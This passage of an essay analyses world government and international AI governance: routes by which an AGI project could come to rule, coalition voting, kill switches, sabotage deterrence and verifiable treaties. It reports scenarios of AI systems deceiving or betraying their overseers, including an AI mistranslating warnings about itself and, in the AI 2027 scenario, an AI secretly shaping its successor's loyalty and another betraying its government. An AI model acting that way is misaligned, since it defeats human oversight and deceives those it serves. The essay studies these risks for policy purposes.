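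Some problems in law and diplomacy would remain even if translation matched the best human work. Negotiators sometimes agree on a text because it is vague. In 1967, the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, without saying whether this meant all of them. The French version reads more naturally as "from the territories", and governments have argued about the difference ever since. A better translator could point out the ambiguity but would have no authority to resolve it. A world state would need courts to do that, along with a rule about which version counts.

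If people without a common language can communicate only through AI, whoever controls the translation system can change what they hear. A government could soften foreign criticism of its leaders, and an AI system with goals of its own could mistranslate warnings about itself. Few users would notice, because they could not read the original. Using several translation systems from independent developers would help, as long as the systems did not share a fault.

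A shared second language would let people check official translations against the originals, and not everyone would have to speak it well. If one person in ten could read it, as with English in India, about 800 million people could make the comparison and tell their neighbours about any errors.

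## How a world state could form, and how it might stay democratic

A shared culture and a common language could make a world state easier to govern, but they would not create one. Countries could unite gradually by consent, or one power could conquer the rest. The first project to build AGI could also become so powerful that it governed the world without anyone having set it up as a government. The route affects how dangerous the years before unification are and who holds power afterward.

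### Consent and conquest

Countries that join by consent can hold out for a constitution they trust, so this route probably offers the best chance of a democratic world state. It is also very slow. Six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951, and the European Union that grew out of it still has no army of its own. Disasters can speed up such changes. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) points out that governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. Some advocates of world government think creating one would take another global disaster. An AI accident could lead governments to create one if it frightened them badly but left them able to act.

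Until then, this route would do little to slow the AI race. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries. Governments that cannot agree on a limited treaty are unlikely to merge their armies before advanced AI arrives. A partial union might make matters worse if it left two hostile blocs.

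Conquest could be faster, but the conqueror would have to defeat countries with nuclear weapons. It would want powerful AI weapons before anyone else had them, so preparing for conquest would speed up the race. Afterwards it would rule billions of people who had never agreed to its authority. Even a conqueror with free elections at home might refuse them the vote, because they would outnumber its own citizens.

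### From an AI project to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how an AI project could come to rule the world in four steps:

1. The project decides what instructions its AGI will follow. The most obvious arrangement gives its governing board the last word, both where the instructions are unclear and when someone wants to change them. The board then controls the AGI and the systems it goes on to build.
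2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows. This is an intelligence explosion.
3. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
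4. The project's leaders decide what happens next. They could give power back, for instance by publishing the models, but nobody could make them do it.

MacAskill and Hadshar give no probability for this sequence. If each step had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have about a 6% chance. A board could rule through the AGI only if developers had solved the alignment problem, because otherwise the AGI might ignore the board's instructions.

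The intelligence explosion is also uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI does as much research as people do, progress should accelerate sharply, perhaps fitting a century of technological change into a decade. Its reason is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. But slow experiments or chip shortages could hold progress back. MacAskill says in a companion note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), that he now gives more weight to the possibility that an explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted.

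It is also unclear whether one project would be far enough ahead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and imagines two rivals only a month behind the leader. Even a month could matter, though. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagine AI research eventually running 200 times as fast as without AI's help, which would make a month's lead worth almost 17 years of ordinary research. But they also expect research at that speed to reach diminishing returns within weeks or months, and a rival could then catch up.

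Other countries could also step in before the lead became decisive. They might threaten war, or refuse to supply chip-making equipment, unless the leading country shared its AI. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A consortium of governments would face fewer outside opponents and could control the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend such a consortium as protection against dictatorship, but it would also make a world government more likely.

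### The world government in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario with two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and AI kills nearly everyone. The other, the "slowdown" ending, leads to a world government.

In this ending, an American company called OpenBrain finds that its most capable AI has been secretly planning to make its successor loyal to itself, and shuts it down. The President has the company absorb most of five competitors' computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A committee of technology executives and government officials, including the President, controls the new AI's instructions. In 2028 this AI makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and the Chinese AI betrays its government. Pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030, and the government's own AI systems sabotage the crackdown.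 A bloodless coup, aided by drones, leads to elections. Countries then join "a highly-federalized world government under United Nations branding but obvious US control".

The countries formally consent to join, but only after one AI project has become dominant and helped to overthrow its main opponent. An appendix leaves open who really rules. The committee might hand its power to Congress and eventually to the public, or keep it indefinitely. Kokotajlo and colleagues think its members would probably have settled this among themselves in 2028, two years before the world government forms. If so, a constitution written in 2030 would matter much less than the rules for controlling the AI in 2028.

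*AI 2027* is a forecast, not a recommendation, and its writers consider the slowdown ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic. A later note explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Introducing Plan A*, co-author Scott Alexander describes the team's newer proposal, which relies on joint regulation of AI with China instead of American victory.

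### The danger before unification

A country that expects a foreign AI project to absorb it has reason to act before the project succeeds. MacAskill and Hadshar write that it might steal the model's weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the project's data centres.

A simple example shows when an attack could look worthwhile. Suppose a country rates the loss of its independence as 100 units of harm and sees an 80% chance that the leading project will absorb it. A strike would reduce this chance to 20%, but retaliation would do the country 40 units of harm. The strike would reduce the expected harm from absorption by 60, more than the 40 from retaliation, so the country would attack. If it trusted a guarantee that cut the harm from absorption to 50, the strike would reduce the expected harm by only 30, and the country would hold back.

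*AI 2027* includes all of these dangers except the strike. Chinese spies copy an American model's weights in under two hours. American cyberattacks slow Chinese AI research by 25% and later by 40%, and China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Chinese leaders suspect that their own AI is misaligned, but they fear falling further behind and settle for a quick, inadequate fix, and the AI later betrays them. Efforts to hold back a rival can therefore make the rival's AI more dangerous to everyone.

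The chance to found a world state could also make the leaders more reckless. A country that falls behind in an ordinary technology race loses money and influence, but in this one it might also lose its independence. In the 2013 race model, that would mean more enmity between the teams and a higher risk of disaster. A world state might end the race once it existed, but the competition to found one could cause a disaster first.

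Threats might also lead to a fairer arrangement. MacAskill suggests that democracies outside the United States could bargain as a group for a share of control. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. The group could also threaten to build its own AGI, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. But carrying out that threat would add another competitor to the race.

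### Several governments in control

MacAskill and Hadshar recommend several features for an AGI project that might become a world government. They argue only that this possibility makes each feature more desirable, not that the feature is best all things considered.

They would put governments in charge of AGI instead of a company. By default, a company would align its AGI to its chief executive or to its system of governance. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even an effective board would answer to shareholders instead of the public. They admit that governments might manage the technical dangers less competently than companies and face fewer checks, partly because governments command the police, whom companies have to obey.

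Sharing control between governments is meant to address that problem. Suppose that the leader of any democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If one government controls the project, the risk is 20%. If four governments would all have to agree, and their leaders' ambitions are independent, it is

0.2⁴ = 0.16%

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a war or a terrorist attack could make several governments more authoritarian at once. If there were a 2% chance of a crisis that made all four leaders want autocracy, the total risk would be about 2.2%. That would be more than ten times the risk under independence, but still far below 20%.

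The calculation also assumes that each government can say no. In MacAskill's more detailed plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone. The other eight founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Major decisions, such as changing the AI's basic instructions or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block such a decision, and so could the United States alone.

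Votes would mean little if the American government could seize the data centres, half of which would be on its territory. MacAskill suggests giving the leaders of every founding country kill switches for the data centres. He also suggests encrypting the model's weights and dividing the key among the nine founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them.

A method called secret sharing makes this possible. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one other point on the line. A single point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. With a more complicated curve, recovering the secret can require six points.

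This protects stored copies better than running ones. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building might then copy it. Nine sets of kill switches would also give hackers and blackmailers more targets. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

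### A coalition of democracies or all countries

The nine founders have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. MacAskill calls this membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control over AGI. He and Hadshar expect the United States to reject a global democracy because it would lose too much power. If other countries insisted on one, the United States might build AGI alone.

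They also argue that including everyone would add relatively little to the variety of moral views in the project. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number represented by a factor of 100 million, while moving from several hundred million to 8 billion increases it by a factor of only about ten. Neither a project representing several hundred million people nor one representing everyone alive would represent future generations, who will probably far outnumber the people alive now.

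This is a weak defence against the charge of illegitimacy. By the same reasoning, a country could give the vote to only a tenth of its citizens and lose little, as long as that tenth held varied opinions. People want a vote partly to protect their own interests, and a varied electorate in rich countries could still ignore the interests of Nigerians. A government that excluded nine-tenths of humanity would also need more force to make them obey. Excluding China would leave the strongest competitor outside, although MacAskill would encourage it to join later as an ordinary member. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues instead propose an agreement to halt dangerous AI development, centred on a coalition led jointly by the United States and China.

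MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a global democracy might be more likely to become authoritarian. They cite a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

The original survey is less alarming. In Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), the median for all 24 countries was also 31%, and national figures ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% does not appear there and is probably an average weighted by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in these countries, so it would account for more than half of the 64 points. The weighted figure is still the relevant one for a world parliament in which every person's vote counts equally.

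However, people who approve of a strong leader do not necessarily want to abolish elections. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* reports that a median of 77% also considered representative democracy a good system. When asked how to improve their democracy, almost nobody suggested replacing it. Respondents were judging ways to govern their own country, not the world. The United States, which would have most of the votes in MacAskill's plan, showed more support for a strong leader than about half of the other countries.

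### Fixed and weighted votes

If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by increasing its population. This would normally take generations, but MacAskill and Hadshar expect advanced AI to make much faster growth possible, for example through digital people whom the law counted as citizens. A country with 100 million of a coalition's 1 billion citizens would have a majority within four years if its population doubled every year while the others' stayed the same. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore fix each country's share of the votes in advance.

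They would also give larger countries more votes. With one vote per country, an Icelander would have nearly 900 times as much voting power as an American, and the United States would be unlikely to join.

Fixed shares become unfair as populations change, as MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge. Until 1832, the nearly deserted English settlement of Old Sarum sent two members to Parliament while the growing city of Manchester sent none. The people who benefit from an outdated system often have the power to keep it. A world state could adjust the shares every ten years but limit how much each could change, which would slow an attempt to take power through population growth.

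In MacAskill's plan, the starting shares are already far from equal, because votes depend mainly on investment. He reserves 10% of the equity for all countries that follow the rules, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9%, although it has more than a sixth of the world's people. Only countries that provide more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board, so India would have to invest to get one.

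### A charter with a date for renegotiation

Nobody knows how to design a good world government for a world with superintelligence, so MacAskill and Hadshar want the first arrangement to be temporary. People could then draw up a better one after more thought and with AI's help. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

The precedent is Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States wanted a system under its own leadership, partly to gain a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. The members signed an interim agreement in 1964, and a permanent one took effect in 1973. The United States started with 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement limited any member to 40%.

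The United States gave up this power while it still needed its partners, who ran the telephone networks at the other end of the satellite links. After an intelligence explosion, the leading country might not need partners. If a century's worth of progress happened in a decade, fifty years' worth would happen in the five years before the deadline, and the weaker members could lose all their bargaining power. The leading country could then refuse every proposal and keep the interim rules in force.

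An earlier deadline would help, such as one before the project is allowed to build superintelligence. The charter could also make the board's powers expire if the members fail to agree. Expiry would be dangerous if nobody else could control the AI, so the charter would have to name a caretaker with authority to keep systems secure but not to build new ones.

### Promises to countries outside

To discourage theft and attacks, MacAskill would offer countries outside the project a share of its benefits if they stopped training the most advanced models. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, some equity and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

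The promise of sovereignty is the hardest to believe because nothing could force a project with a decisive strategic advantage to keep it. This is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem. The threat to cut off trade could also make an excluded country feel it was already under attack.

Outsiders would have more reason to trust the promise if they could enforce it, for instance by holding some of the kill switches or controlling part of the chip supply. MacAskill and Hadshar are understandably reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power, since such a government might use a kill switch for blackmail. But a promise that depends entirely on the project's goodwill may not prevent a strike.

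### Dividing power inside the state

Most scholars who favour a world government want it to follow subsidiarity, which leaves each decision to the lowest level of government that can handle it, according to Ghassim and Pauli. Someone who captured the central government would then still need the cooperation of many others to control daily life.

A federal constitution offers little protection if one member dominates. The German Empire of 1871 was formally a federation, but the king of Prussia was also its emperor. Prussia had 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, and 14 were enough to block any change to the constitution. A world federation in which one country controlled most of the AI could become similarly unequal, whatever rights its charter gave the others.

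Separation of powers could apply directly to the AI. One body could write its instructions, another could operate it, and a court could order it to stop. *AI 2027* adds that developers could train military AI to obey the law and to stay out of a constitutional crisis when the law is unclear. They could also train AI systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone secretly change the goals of future systems. In the story, every committee member can read the others' conversations with the most powerful AI, so nobody can use it to plot in secret. The AI also gives both presidential candidates roughly equal help in the 2028 election.

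These safeguards depend on people who can check that the AI follows its instructions and resist if it does not. Member countries could do this better if they had their own experts, data centres and perhaps soldiers. But the more force they held, the weaker the central government's monopoly on force would be, and the more easily they could break away and restart the race. A world state would have to decide how much of this danger to accept in exchange for protection against tyranny.

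### Public support for a world government

Ghassim and Pauli tested how people's opinions of a world government depend on its form. Between 2018 and 2021, they surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries that together have 54% of the world's population. They asked each person about one version, chosen at random. Some heard only of "a world government". Others heard that it would be democratic, that it would deal only with global issues such as climate change and peace, or both.

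| Version | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

The public, like constitutional theorists, therefore cares about democracy and limited powers. Support also tended to be higher in countries with larger populations and in those that were poorer, less free or less powerful. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in such countries may hope to gain rights and influence. Support for the democratic version was among the strongest in India and Indonesia, although Pew found unusually high approval of authoritarian rule in both.

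This support may not be deep. The 69% who favoured the full version includes the 28% of respondents who chose only "somewhat support". The question did not mention giving up national armies or paying taxes to a world government, and the survey offered no neutral answer. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* also found that most people do not regard current global governance as highly undemocratic, so many may like the idea of a world government without feeling an urgent need for one.

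The United States was the only country where a majority opposed every version of a world government. There, 55% opposed even a democratic one with limited powers, and 70% opposed one described without details. Other surveys have found American majorities in favour of a "global democracy", so the wording matters. But a world state formed by consent would need the support of the United States, where public opposition was highest, and MacAskill's coalition would give the country 52% of the votes.

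## Ways to govern AI while power stays divided

Countries could make advanced AI safer without merging into one state. They could threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, sign a treaty and check that everyone keeps it, build advanced AI together, or develop technology that makes attacks fail. All four approaches keep power divided, so if one country became a tyranny, there would still be free countries outside it. But the powers would also still compete with each other.

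### How the fishers of Alanya shared the sea

A fisher who takes too many fish keeps the extra catch, while everyone who fishes in the same water shares the loss. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people in this position will ruin a shared resource unless a state manages it or divides it into private property. An AI race is similar, because a developer that cuts corners on safety may win the race but puts everyone at risk. If Hardin was right, only a world state could stop countries from racing.

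The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had solved such problems themselves. Assadi describes one of her examples, the Turkish fishing town of Alanya. In the 1970s, its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places, far enough apart that the boats did not interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting places, and each boat moved one place along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. No outside authority patrolled the water. A fisher who arrived at a good place on his assigned day would see anyone who had taken it, and had good reason to object.

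The leading AI powers resemble the fishers in some ways, since they are few and deal with each other constantly. Countries have also cooperated on a much larger scale, for example to stop using the gases that damaged the ozone layer. But a secret AI project is harder to detect than cheating was in Alanya, and it might give its owner a lead that nobody could reverse, rather than just a good day's catch. The fishers also lived under a state that could punish violence, and Ostrom noted that Turkish law recognised their cooperative's role in making local rules.

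Her finding is therefore good evidence that rival powers could follow rules about things they do openly and often, such as reporting accidents or testing models before release. It is weaker evidence that they could stop each other from making a final sprint to superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a harsher way to prevent that sprint. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They named the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction.

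If one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it lost control of the AI or used it against them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that the rivals would therefore disable the project, through means such as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. A country that foresaw this would have little reason to start such a project.

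MAIM requires no treaty and very little trust. It would slow both sides, unlike an attempt to win the race by crippling an opponent. If it worked, it would make it less likely that people lose control of AI or that one country uses AI to rule the others. It would do little about terrorists who misuse AI, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose separate measures, such as tighter control of AI chips.

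The threat has to be very reliable. Suppose that a country values superintelligence at 100 and would lose 20 if a rival sabotaged its project. If the chance of successful sabotage is q, starting the project is worth

100(1 − q) − 20q = 100 − 120q

The country will hold back only if q is above 83%. A rival with a 90% chance of noticing the project in time, and then an 80% chance of stopping it, would succeed only 72% of the time. If the rival threatened further retaliation that raised the country's loss from a failed project from 20 to 50, a 67% chance of success would be enough. But that threat would also make a failed project more likely to end in war.

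An attempt to build superintelligence may be especially hard to notice in time. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but ordinary AI research can become such an attempt without any obvious turning point. A government that reacts too late loses its chance to stop the project, but if it reacts too early, it may attack a project that threatened nobody.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if developers learned to protect their projects very well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent. A government would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power's data centres and letting it win the race. Security measures that keep AI away from thieves and terrorists could therefore make deterrence more dangerous.

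These objections do not show that countries could avoid the situation. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, with human extinction as the worst foreseeable result. Rivals might attack such a programme even if nobody had adopted MAIM as a policy. If so, governments would do better to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack, and such an agreement would be a step towards a treaty.

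### Treaties that countries can check

A treaty could replace the threat of sabotage with inspections, but it would have to overcome Fearon's two obstacles, which are that states have private information and cannot make binding promises. Assadi suggests new technology might weaken both obstacles.

Inspections usually reassure one country by exposing another's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might avoid this. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. Ben puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Ann tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

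A laboratory might similarly prove that it had trained a model with less computing power than a treaty allowed, without revealing how the model worked. However, the proof would cover only the computers that inspectors knew about, so they would still have to look for secret data centres.

Deposits could make countries' promises more believable. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty each deposit a large sum in advance. A country that broke the treaty would lose money it had already paid, so nobody would have to persuade it to pay a fine. To deter cheating, the deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If a country could gain $50 billion by cheating and had a 25% chance of being caught, it would have to deposit more than $200 billion.

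This could work when cheating would bring only an ordinary commercial advantage. It would probably fail for superintelligence, which might be worth more than any deposit and might let the cheater take its money back by force. A great power could also put pressure on almost any bank or neutral country that held the money. Cryptographic services can already hold deposits without a bank, but Assadi notes that criminals are their main users.

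Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce the treaty, which Bostrom and Carl Shulman call "treaty bots". For AI, this could mean a device in every large data centre that switched off the chips if the owner broke an agreed limit. Each side would have to be sure the other had not hidden a flaw in the device. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, invited programmers to write software for a fictional disarmament treaty that would check whether an object was a real nuclear weapon. The software had to cheat but look honest to expert readers. The winning program could pass an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine weapon, so a country could have earned credit for dismantling fakes.

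Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour openness over deception. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to make treaties easy, because the systems could show each other their code and prove that they would keep a promise. Assadi responds that if those systems resemble today's, they will consist of enormous networks of numbers that even they may not be able to interpret.

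A treaty that worked could slow the race and reduce the danger of war, while preserving independent countries that could resist a tyranny elsewhere. It would be less useful against the misuse of models that people had already copied. Enforcement would also be uneven. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds they are trying to build a bomb. An AI agency could offer access to chips and models on similar terms, but the United States and China would hardly need its help.

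### A joint project or an emergency convention

Countries would have fewer secrets to protect from each other if they built advanced AI together. Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the United States and eight other founding members would train the most advanced models for AI research only in a joint project. If the project had a large enough lead, it could pause for a few months at a dangerous point without being overtaken. It could also ban especially risky uses, and it would have fewer models to protect from theft.

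MacAskill compared this plan with three alternatives. He expects allies to restrain a joint project more than anyone could restrain one run by the US government alone, and he expects private companies to race more. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he considers it less feasible, and countries might block each other's decisions in the Security Council. His main worries about his own plan are bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power.

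The project might also bring AGI sooner. To get well ahead of its competitors, it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a run ten times as large could cost $10 trillion. He would accept faster progress in exchange for the ability to stop and start development. That trade is worthwhile only if the members stop when they need to. A country outside the project might also respond to its training runs by racing harder.

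Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises a more selective approach. The project would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and would encourage AI that helps people make forecasts or think about ethics. Companies would have less reason to object, but it is unclear whether developers could separate the dangerous abilities from the rest, because a system that is very good at ordinary programming may also be good at AI research.

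A joint project might reduce the risks of racing and misuse, but it could become a world government. It would keep power divided only as long as its members could restrain it and each other.

The series also proposes an international convention that would let countries keep their own projects. When AI reached an agreed level of ability, the United States would pause its most advanced development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. If the United States has a long lead, a month's pause would use up little of it. In September 2026, President Trump estimated the American lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

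A month is very little time for diplomacy. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, even though the great powers had prepared a draft the year before. The convention would therefore work only if governments had treaties nearly ready before the pause began. Companies might also dispute whether their models had reached the threshold, and Forethought acknowledges that enforcement and technical details may not work in practice.

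### Technology that favours defence

Countries would need fewer agreements if they could protect themselves from each other's AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this case in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants faster development of technologies that make defence easier than attack and do not depend on a central authority. He calls this "d/acc", where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air to slow the spread of disease and software that developers can mathematically prove to be free of certain flaws.

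This approach is most promising against misuse. Air filters would work against a new virus whether a terrorist or a careless laboratory released it, without anyone having to monitor the public. Better computer security would also make it harder for an AI system to escape or for a foreign government to steal it.

Very strong defences could also protect a country from competition. Assadi gives the example of the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, whom farming peoples could not reach until ships improved. Similarly, a country that nobody could conquer might refuse to use a dangerous kind of AI even if its rivals used it.

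The cautious countries would need extremely efficient defences if they were much poorer than their rivals. Suppose they produced 5% of the world's output and their rivals produced 95%. If each side spent the same share of its output on the conflict, the rivals would spend 19 times as much. The cautious countries would then be safe only if blocking an attack cost less than a nineteenth of what it cost to launch.

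A defensive invention can also help an attacker. A country that could block every nuclear missile would no longer have to fear retaliation, and Assadi names this as a possible route to world conquest. Giving the same defense to every country at once might avoid that danger, but whichever country invented it would have a strong reason to keep it to itself.

Defences are also least reliable against an AI that is much more intelligent than the people who designed the defences. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin suggested a worldwide "soft pause" in case milder measures, such as making AI users and developers legally liable for harm, were not enough. The pause would cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial-scale AI hardware would need regular permission from international bodies to keep running. Buterin is a prominent supporter of decentralised defence,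 but he still saw a possible need for an off switch that countries would control together.

### When competition decides the outcome

These four approaches might prevent a disaster but still allow what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition shapes the world in a way almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although humanity never chose this.

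AI could lead to a similar change. If digital minds did most of the world's work, their owners might keep copying and modifying the most productive ones. The minds that worked hardest would become the most common, and their goals might slowly move away from anything people wanted. In an extreme case Bostrom has described, they would lose the capacity for conscious experience because it gave them no economic advantage.

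An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad, and competition has produced much that people value, but the practices that spread most may not be the best.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- A world government bans practices that give competitors an advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants.
- Separate powers coordinate well enough to stop those practices themselves.
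- Defence is so much easier than attack that each power can ignore what its competitors do.

If competition is certain to decide the outcome when all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose that someone puts these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50%. The result is

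0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least 21%. It could be higher, because meeting one of the conditions would not guarantee success. For instance, a world government might not use its power, or might eventually break up. Assadi points out that even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life.

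The figures are illustrative, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate. If competition had only an 80% chance of deciding the outcome if none of the three conditions were met, the minimum would be about 17%. The 21% also assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to AI first. A 10% chance that one of these happens would lower the minimum to 19%. Only someone very optimistic would get a minimum below 1%, for example by giving each condition at least an 80% chance of being met if the earlier ones were not.

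The formula also gives a world state no special advantage in reducing this minimum, because halving any of the three probabilities halves the result. If better treaties raised the chance of strong coordination from 40% to 70%, the minimum would fall to 10.5%. To get the same reduction from world government, its probability would have to rise from 30% to 65%. Assadi suggests that promoting cooperation between countries may be more promising, because a world government would increase the risk of global tyranny.

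Modern countries seem to have a lot of freedom to ignore competition. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer and could help their economies. Assadi thinks this freedom may not last. People today are rich enough to afford some inefficient choices, and technology changes too quickly for the most competitive practices to displace all the others. If growth and invention slowed, competition might become much harder to resist.

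Expansion into space could also make coordination harder, because distant colonies would be difficult to govern. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an informal online exchange, one participant suggests forbidding colonies until a good world government exists, but then notes that only a world government could enforce the ban.

### Whether a world state would escape gradual disempowerment

Competition could also take power from people even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do this work better and more cheaply, companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to those that did not.

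Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can more easily ignore what citizens want. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position, and it might also have automated police to deal with protests.

This loss of power might be hard to notice. The economy could grow, crime could fall and elections could continue while officials relied on AI to write laws that no person fully understood. In a more extreme case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income is an obvious remedy, but it would make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

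Kulveit and colleagues name three reasons for governments to replace people with AI: competition with other countries, efficiency, and greater control over officials and the public. A world state would remove only the first, but would still have a substantial advantage. It could require judges to be human or tax AI labour heavily without falling behind a less careful country, whereas separate countries would have to coordinate such limits.

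However, a world government would still want cheap administration and obedient officials, and companies within its borders would still compete. Such a government might also need its citizens less than other governments do. Rivalry between countries has encouraged governments to educate their people and extend political rights, because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A world state would lack much of this incentive even before AI replaced any workers or soldiers.

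Checks and balances might not be enough to control a superintelligent AI. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers one that holds limited public authority. He applies six tests, including whether people could hold it to account, correct it and challenge its decisions, and finds structural failures in four. Ordinarily one check can work when another fails, as when a court stops an unlawful decision that a parliament has overlooked. But if nobody can understand the AI's reasoning, both may fail together.

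Rost thinks better institutions might keep the AI's powers limited and help the system survive a crisis. He is more doubtful that these institutions could give people reasons they can understand, or real control over an AI permanently more capable than they are. A world state could avoid this problem by refusing to give such AI authority and enforcing that refusal everywhere. If it gave AI authority instead, no country run by people would remain for comparison. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A world state would make a good plan easier to enforce, but only if someone found one first.

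### International AI governance in late 2026

International cooperation on AI still consists mainly of discussion and shared evidence. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that scientists cannot yet guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also noted that governments need evidence to make good rules but may not get it until it is too late to act.

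The panel found that the world already has more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines but that hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). The panel cannot regulate anything. It is due to publish a fuller report in 2027, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

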